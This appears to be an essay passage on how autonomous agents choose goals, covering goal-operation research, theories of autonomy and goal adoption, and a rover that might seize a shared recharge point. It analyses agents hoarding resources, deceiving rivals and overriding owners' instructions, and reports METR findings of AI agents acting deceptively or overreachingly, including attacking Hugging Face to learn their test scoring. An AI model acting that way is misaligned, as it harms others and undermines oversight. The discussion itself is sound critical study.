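### Whether to fix a problem or work around it

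Dora's goals all came from gaps in its knowledge. An agent whose work goes wrong must instead choose between forming a new goal to deal with the problem and leaving the problem alone to turn to another goal it already has. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021), in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, studied this choice with a simulated underwater vehicle.

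The vehicle surveys part of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off the coast of the US state of Georgia. It has 600 units of time to search 25 square cells for "hot spots", where many fish carry acoustic tags. Fish called remoras sometimes attach themselves to the vehicle, and each one halves its speed. The vehicle can shake them off by gliding backwards.

With the best of three search methods, the vehicle found 57 per cent of the hot spots when it formed a goal to remove the remoras, compared with 15 per cent when it ignored them.

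Kondrakunta and colleagues then added currents, which push the vehicle off course, and blockades, which close the path between two cells. When something unexpected happens, their agent identifies two candidate goals, a new one that responds to the problem and the best of its remaining survey goals. It then estimates which of its existing goals the problem affects. If the problem affects that survey goal, the agent deals with the problem first. Otherwise, it continues the survey.

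A remora slows the vehicle wherever it goes, so the agent removes it. A blockade on the way to one cell doesn't prevent the agent from surveying another, so it goes to the other cell instead of stopping to investigate.

They compared this agent with one that always turned to another survey goal and one that always responded to the problem. Each agent made 100 runs from different starting points, with a single hot spot to find. The published scores correspond to the following numbers of hot spots found.

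| Unexpected events | Always turns to another goal | Always responds to the problem | Checks which goals are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | 62 | 67 | 84 |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | 54 | 65 | 79 |

These numbers are more informative than the agents' accuracy, which was at least 98 per cent in every case. Only one of the 25 cells was a hot spot, so an agent that never reported any would be correct for 96 per cent of the cells.

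The rule needs no scores for importance or urgency, which makes it easy to apply to other tasks. But it doesn't account for whether a repair is still worth the time. Suppose one remora has halved the vehicle's speed, R units of time remain, and removing the remora takes c units. Removing it leaves R − c units of travel at full speed, while leaving it attached gives the equivalent of R/2, so removal is worthwhile only if R is more than 2c. If removal takes 10 units, the vehicle should ignore the remora during the last 20 units of the mission. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that surveying another cell can be better near the deadline, but their rule would still choose removal because the remora affects every survey goal.

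The tests also took place entirely in simulation, with stationary fish, and both comparison agents followed inflexible policies. An agent that weighed the time lost against the time saved would have been harder to beat. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) followed this work with a more general procedure for managing goals, in which an agent may also hand a goal to another agent better equipped to achieve it.

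## What justifies an agent in adopting a goal nobody assigned

A robot can rank its goals sensibly and still have goals it shouldn't pursue. Suppose a Mars rover like Coddington's shares a recharge point with rovers from another space agency. It forms three goals nobody assigned: to recharge, to take unrequested pictures, and to keep the other rovers off the recharge point. Most people would accept the recharging, tolerate the pictures and object to blocking the other rovers. Yet a drive or a hand-written rule could produce any of these goals.

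An agent is justified in adopting a goal if there are good enough reasons to pursue it, taking into account its effects on others. This is separate from whether the goal is the agent's own, which depends on where it came from. A burglar's plan, for example, may be entirely the burglar's own and still be unjustified.

### Cups, robots and the motivation of greed

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, gave a formal account of what makes a goal an agent's own. They divide things into three nested classes:

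- An object has attributes and can perform certain actions.
- An agent is an object that serves a goal, whether or not it represents that goal.
- An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it can generate goals.

Luck and d'Inverno use the word "agent" unusually broadly. Under their definition, a cup on a desk is just an object, but when someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. This definition lets them trace goals to their source, which in the cup's case is the drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous.

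An autonomous agent's goals come from its motivations, which don't derive from anything else. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed, which isn't a goal but can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They also describe a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it can form the goal of recharging when its power is low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

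*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) explains how an agent chooses its own goals. The agent has a store of known goals and estimates how much each possible set of new goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has. It then adopts the set that would satisfy them most overall. A greedy agent therefore commits a robbery only if its other motivations permit it.

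Suppose robbing the bank would add 8 points for greed and subtract 10 for safety. The total is −2, so the agent is better off adopting no new goal. If the agent cared less about safety and subtracted only 5, the total would be 3, and it would rob the bank unless it knew of a better goal. The harm to the bank's customers affects the total only if one of the agent's motivations concerns other people.

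In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, Huber (1999) objected that this definition doesn't require the motivations to originate inside the agent. Someone else could control them completely and the agent would still count as autonomous. Huber proposed measuring autonomy by the number of layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. An agent that accepts every plan it receives has little autonomy by this measure. It would have more if it first checked whether a plan would erase its hard drive.

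The objection is a good one if somebody can reset the motivations at will. If ground control could raise the rover's greed whenever it wanted a bank robbed, the robbery would in effect be ground control's goal. But the objection can't rest only on the motivations having an outside origin, because people's motivations also come from evolution and upbringing. Counting layers is also a flawed measure, because five checks that approve everything would score higher than one careful check.

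An agent can also generate its own goals while depending on others to achieve them. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish a strong view of autonomy, as the ability to generate goals, from a weak view, as independence from others. A rover that needs a lander to relay its pictures to Earth is less independent, but it can still generate its own goal of taking them.

### Taking on another's goal

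An autonomous agent can also adopt someone else's goals. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with only executive autonomy decides how to achieve the goals it receives, like a rover that chooses its own route to a place ground control has named. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own and adopts another's goal only if it has its own reasons to.

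Castelfranchi proposed a "double filter" to protect this control. As Huber describes it, the agent reasons about outside information before accepting it, and outside influences can change the agent's goals only by changing its beliefs. Suppose another rover reports that its battery is nearly empty and asks ours to leave the recharge point. Our rover must first decide whether to believe the report, and then whether the other rover's need is a reason to move. Without such filters, anyone with a transmitter could control the rover by sending it goals.

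The other rover could offer to carry some of our rover's samples in return, which might give our rover a reason to move. But the offer would not be evidence that the other rover's battery is low. Under what Castelfranchi calls "Pascal law", promises and threats can change what an agent has reason to do, but not what it believes.

Castelfranchi's term for the condition is "self-interested goal adoption", which makes it sound as if autonomous agents must be selfish. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, explained that they need not be, and described three kinds of motive for adopting another's goal:

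- **Instrumental:** the agent expects something in return, like Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner in order to be paid.
- **Cooperative:** both agents need each other for a goal they share, such as clearing a rock from a path they both use.
- **Altruistic:** the agent helps without doing so for any further advantage of its own, which Castelfranchi considers rare.

In each case, the agent holds the goal because it believes the other agent has it, and drops the goal when it stops believing this. If our rover moved away and then learned that the other rover had found power elsewhere, it would drop the goal of leaving the recharge point free. Two rovers that each have the goal of recharging have similar goals, but neither has adopted the other's goal.

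An agent can also serve a goal without adopting it. In an example from Luck and colleagues, Steve incapacitates Mark and uses him as a hat stand. Mark then serves Steve's goal of storing hats, though he never agreed to it.

Castelfranchi's condition protects an agent from being taken over, but it doesn't require the agent's reasons to be good. A rover would satisfy the condition if it helped a second rover block a third in exchange for a share of the power.

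### Motives without an expected reward

Sloman argued in 2009 that an agent's own reason for a goal need not be a reward it expects, such as pleasure or relief. An animal can have an inborn mechanism that creates a motive whenever certain conditions hold, much as a reflex creates a movement. Evolution may preserve the mechanism because the resulting behaviour tends to be useful, even if the animal knows nothing about the benefit and expects no reward. A kitten that chases a ball, for instance, may be practising skills it will need for hunting, but it only has to want to catch the ball.

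MADbot's panorama drive works similarly, because it runs on a clock and doesn't calculate what the rover would gain from another picture. The picture may still be useful, for example if it shows geologists a rock they want to examine.

A defender of the reward theory could reply that satisfying the drive is itself the reward. But if satisfying any motive counts as a reward, the claim that agents act only for rewards is true by definition and explains nothing. The rover would behave the same way if nobody described the reset of its clock as a reward.

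An agent can therefore have a goal of its own that benefits only others, or that benefits nobody until much later. Whether the rover should take its pictures depends on what they are useful for, and the rover may not foresee those uses.

### Four possible grounds

An agent's designer or principal might justify an unassigned goal on any of four grounds. The table shows what each ground would permit if we applied it literally and on its own.

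| Ground | Recharging | Taking unrequested pictures | Keeping other rovers off the recharge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal serves an assigned goal | Yes | Only if the pictures help with the assignment | Yes, if it saves time or reduces risk |
| The designer built in the drive for a purpose | Yes | Yes | Only if the designer wanted the rover to guard its power supply |
| The goal expresses the agent's own motivations | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rover has a motivation to control resources |
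| A principal has permitted the goal or would approve | Almost certainly | Probably, if the rover has time to spare | Only if the principal favours it |

Each ground may also give a reason that other reasons can outweigh. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) proposes that a rational agent selects only goals whose supporting reasons are undefeated, given what it believes. For example, a low battery gives our rover a reason to use the recharge point, but learning that another rover will run out sooner might defeat that reason. The weakness of this test is that it depends on the agent's beliefs. If our rover has no information about the other rovers' batteries, it will never find the objection.

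### When the goal serves an assignment

Suppose ground control has asked a rover for a photograph of a distant rock. The rover's low-battery drive may create the goal of recharging without reference to this request, but the rover will need the power to reach the rock, which seems a good enough reason to recharge.

The unrequested pictures are harder to justify this way, because each panorama uses charge and storage and so makes the assigned photograph slightly harder to take. Ground control might still be glad to have the panorama if the rover has time and power to spare.

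Justifying a goal by whether it serves the assignment also permits too much. Suppose the recharge point is sometimes occupied, and waiting for it makes our rover miss its deadline one time in ten. The rover could remove this risk by parking across the recharge point between trips. Because this helps it take the assigned photograph, it would be justified in blocking the point permanently, however many photographs the other rovers failed to take as a result.

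Carbonell's 1982 list of goals included securing a steady income and misleading rivals. For the rover, controlling the recharge point would be like having a steady income, and the rover could mislead its rivals by reporting that the recharge point was broken. Carbonell also listed protecting property from others, noting that ownership means nothing unless the owner restricts other people's access. Power is useful for almost any task, so nearly any assignment would give the rover a reason to treat the recharge point as its property.

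Present-day AI agents show a related tendency. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or appear to. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored.

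One way to defend this ground is to allow only the means that an assignment makes necessary. This rule would forbid the blockade if the rover could wait its turn, but would allow it if waiting meant missing the deadline.

A better defence is that an assignment has unstated limits. The people who asked for a photograph of a rock surely didn't want it if it meant stranding two other rovers, and a sensible agent would read the request this way. But the justification then depends on what the principal would accept, as well as on whether the goal helps with the task. This defence also doesn't help if the assignment itself is wrong. If ground control ordered the rover to disable another agency's lander, the fact that recharging served this order would be no reason to recharge.

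### When the designer had a purpose

The designer's purpose better justifies taking the pictures. Coddington meant the panorama drive to give the rover useful work between contacts with Earth. This justification also fits Sloman's argument, since the designer's reason for including the drive can make the rover's goal worthwhile even if the rover has no access to that reason.

However, a drive can continue after it stops serving its purpose. Suppose the lander fails permanently, so the rover can no longer send its images to Earth and nobody will ever collect them. The clock will keep running, and the rover will keep using charge to take panoramas.

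The natural reply is that a drive's purpose justifies a goal only when the goal serves that purpose in the present situation. An agent could apply this test if the designer recorded the purpose along with the drive, such as "provide images that scientists can use". After the lander failed, the rover would determine that another panorama couldn't serve this purpose. But if the rover checked every picture this way, the purpose would work like a standing assigned goal, and the pictures would be steps towards it. The rover could then also serve the purpose in ways the designer wouldn't like, such as taking another rover's storage space.

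A designer can also have a bad purpose. An agency might give its rover a drive to occupy the recharge point in order to hold back a competitor. The drive would then work as intended, but the other agency would have just as much reason to complain. A designer's purpose can help justify a goal only if that purpose is defensible.

### When the motivation is the agent's own

The rover's own motivations are the weakest justification for adopting a goal, because they support all three goals equally. The rover recharges out of hunger and takes pictures out of curiosity. If it is also motivated to control resources, keeping the others off the recharge point is just as much its own goal.

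Luck and d'Inverno write that greed provides a reason to rob the bank. Greed does explain why the agent formed that goal. But to decide whether the agent should rob the bank, we need a reason that counts in favour of the robbery, and greed isn't one. If it were, a designer could justify any goal by adding a suitable motivation to the program.

One defense of unassigned goals is that we often accept a person's own motivations as reason enough to pursue something harmless. A stamp collector doesn't have to show that the collection serves an employer or a grand purpose, although wanting stamps doesn't justify stealing them. But we respect the collector's wishes partly because frustrating them would make the collector's life worse. It isn't obvious that a rover loses anything in the same way when it misses a panorama, and a clock showing that the picture is overdue is no evidence that it does.

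Another reply is to build in better motivations. Luck and colleagues argue that on the strong view, by definition, nobody can control an agent's autonomy from outside, but designers can give the agent motivations that constrain and guide its behaviour. A rover with a strong motivation to share would leave the recharge point as soon as its battery was full. This is useful, and may be the most reliable way to restrain a rover that is out of contact. But the motivation to share is justified because it protects the other rovers. Merely having a motivation does not justify it, or greed would be equally justified.

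Luck and his co-authors saw risks in letting an agent follow its own motivations. Luck and d'Inverno warn in *Autonomy* that independence from a user or designer can often be bad, and that the strong form of autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles. Luck and colleagues add that any safety-critical use needs extreme caution and extensive testing, and that other forms of control may be more suitable.

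Their account also makes an agent's restraint depend on its own interests. In one example, someone wants a cup that an office-mate is using as a paperweight. It would be better to ask first, because just taking the cup risks a conflict. An autonomous agent may also choose to accept someone else's authority if that serves its interests. A rover that reasoned this way would respect the others' use of the recharge point only while it had something to fear or gain from them, and would have no reason to do so if it became strong enough to ignore them.

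### When a principal permits it or would approve

Requiring permission for a goal supports the judgements most people would make about the rover. Ground control can tell it to keep its battery charged and to take whatever pictures it likes in its spare time. Ground control hasn't given it permission to keep others off the recharge point, so the rover shouldn't do that.

An agent can read a standing permission too broadly. A rover ordered to keep its battery charged could seem to have permission to blockade the recharge point, since that would help it follow the order. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) argued in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* that adjusting an agent's autonomy would benefit from an explicit theory of delegation that specifies different levels. One level might let the rover choose when to recharge, and a higher one might also let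 it negotiate with other rovers over the recharge point. The permission would then state the limits on the rover's actions as well as their purpose.

Luck and colleagues compare this with training an employee, who gets more freedom as the employer's trust grows. They point out that someone has to recognise when to adjust the agent's freedom. If people do this, they have to check the agent's performance and decide how often to check it. If the agent does it, it has to recognise when its own judgement isn't good enough.

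No list of permissions will cover everything, so an agent sometimes has to guess what its principal would approve. The household robot GAP acts on such a guess when it puts out a bowl before anyone asks for breakfast. Whether it should be allowed to do this depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do and how easily it could ask.

Let p be the probability that the principal would approve, H the harm if the agent acts and the principal would have objected, and c the cost of asking. If the principal always answers correctly, asking is better than acting on a guess when:

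(1 − p)H > c

Suppose GAP estimates an 80 per cent chance that the user wants the bowl, a misplaced bowl does 1 unit of harm, and interrupting the user with a question does 0.5. The expected harm of acting is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so GAP can go ahead without asking. Suppose our rover estimates a 90 per cent chance that ground control would approve of its blockade, but a wrong guess would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of acting is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the rover should ask unless asking would do more harm than that.

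A rover out of contact may be unable to ask in time, but it can still decline to adopt the goal. If the blockade would bring a benefit of 10 when ground control approves, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is less than the expected harm of 10, so the rover should do nothing. But the result depends heavily on the rover's estimate of p. If it wrongly put the chance of approval at 99 per cent, it would calculate an expected harm of only 1, and the blockade would look worthwhile.

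AI developers' published rules rely heavily on permission. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 revisions, limits its models to goals that follow from the instructions that apply to them and rules out others, such as self-preservation or accumulating resources. Read strictly, this would let our rover recharge for a photograph that ground control had requested, but not take over the recharge point in case it needed power later. It would also rule out the pictures unless an instruction covered them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution tells its Claude models to avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that their principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This leaves more room for small initiatives and requires the model to guess what its principals would prohibit when more is at stake.

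Even when an agent correctly guesses that its principal would approve of a goal, that approval may not justify adopting it, because a principal can't give away what belongs to others. If both agencies own the recharge point, ground control's approval doesn't entitle its rover to keep the other agency's rovers away, even if the rover is right that ground control would be delighted with the blockade.

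The best reply is to require permission from everyone with a claim on the recharge point. Suppose the two agencies agree on a timetable that gives our rover the recharge point from two until four. If another rover arrives at three, ours is justified in asking it to wait. Our rover's goal is still to keep another rover off the recharge point, but it now pursues that goal under an arrangement both agencies have accepted.

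The timetable also obliges our rover to leave at four. In BOID, a social agent would put this obligation ahead of its desire for more power. The obligation is a good reason to leave because the agreement is fair and the other agency is relying on it. Its being labelled an obligation wouldn't be enough, since a designer can give an unfair demand the same label. So an agent that puts obligations first needs some way to check who imposed them and with what authority, which is part of what Castelfranchi's filters are for.

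### Help that nobody has authorised

Permission may not always be necessary. Suppose a household robot comes across the small child by the busy road from the first section's example. Helping serves none of its assigned tasks, its designer gave it no drive to protect strangers, and its owners have told it not to get involved with people outside the family. The danger to the child is still a strong reason to help. That reason comes from the child's need, which the four grounds include only if an assignment, a drive or a principal takes it into account.

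The objection to letting robots act on such reasons is that the robots will sometimes be wrong. A robot that ignores its instructions whenever it believes a stranger is in danger will also ignore them when it is mistaken, and its owners may be unable to stop it in time. Someone might also deceive it by faking an emergency.

These are good reasons to limit what a robot does without permission, but they apply more strongly to some actions than others. Picking the child up and carrying them away could be frightening or dangerous if the robot is mistaken, whereas calling out a warning and alerting the nearest adult does little harm, even if the child's parent was standing just out of view.
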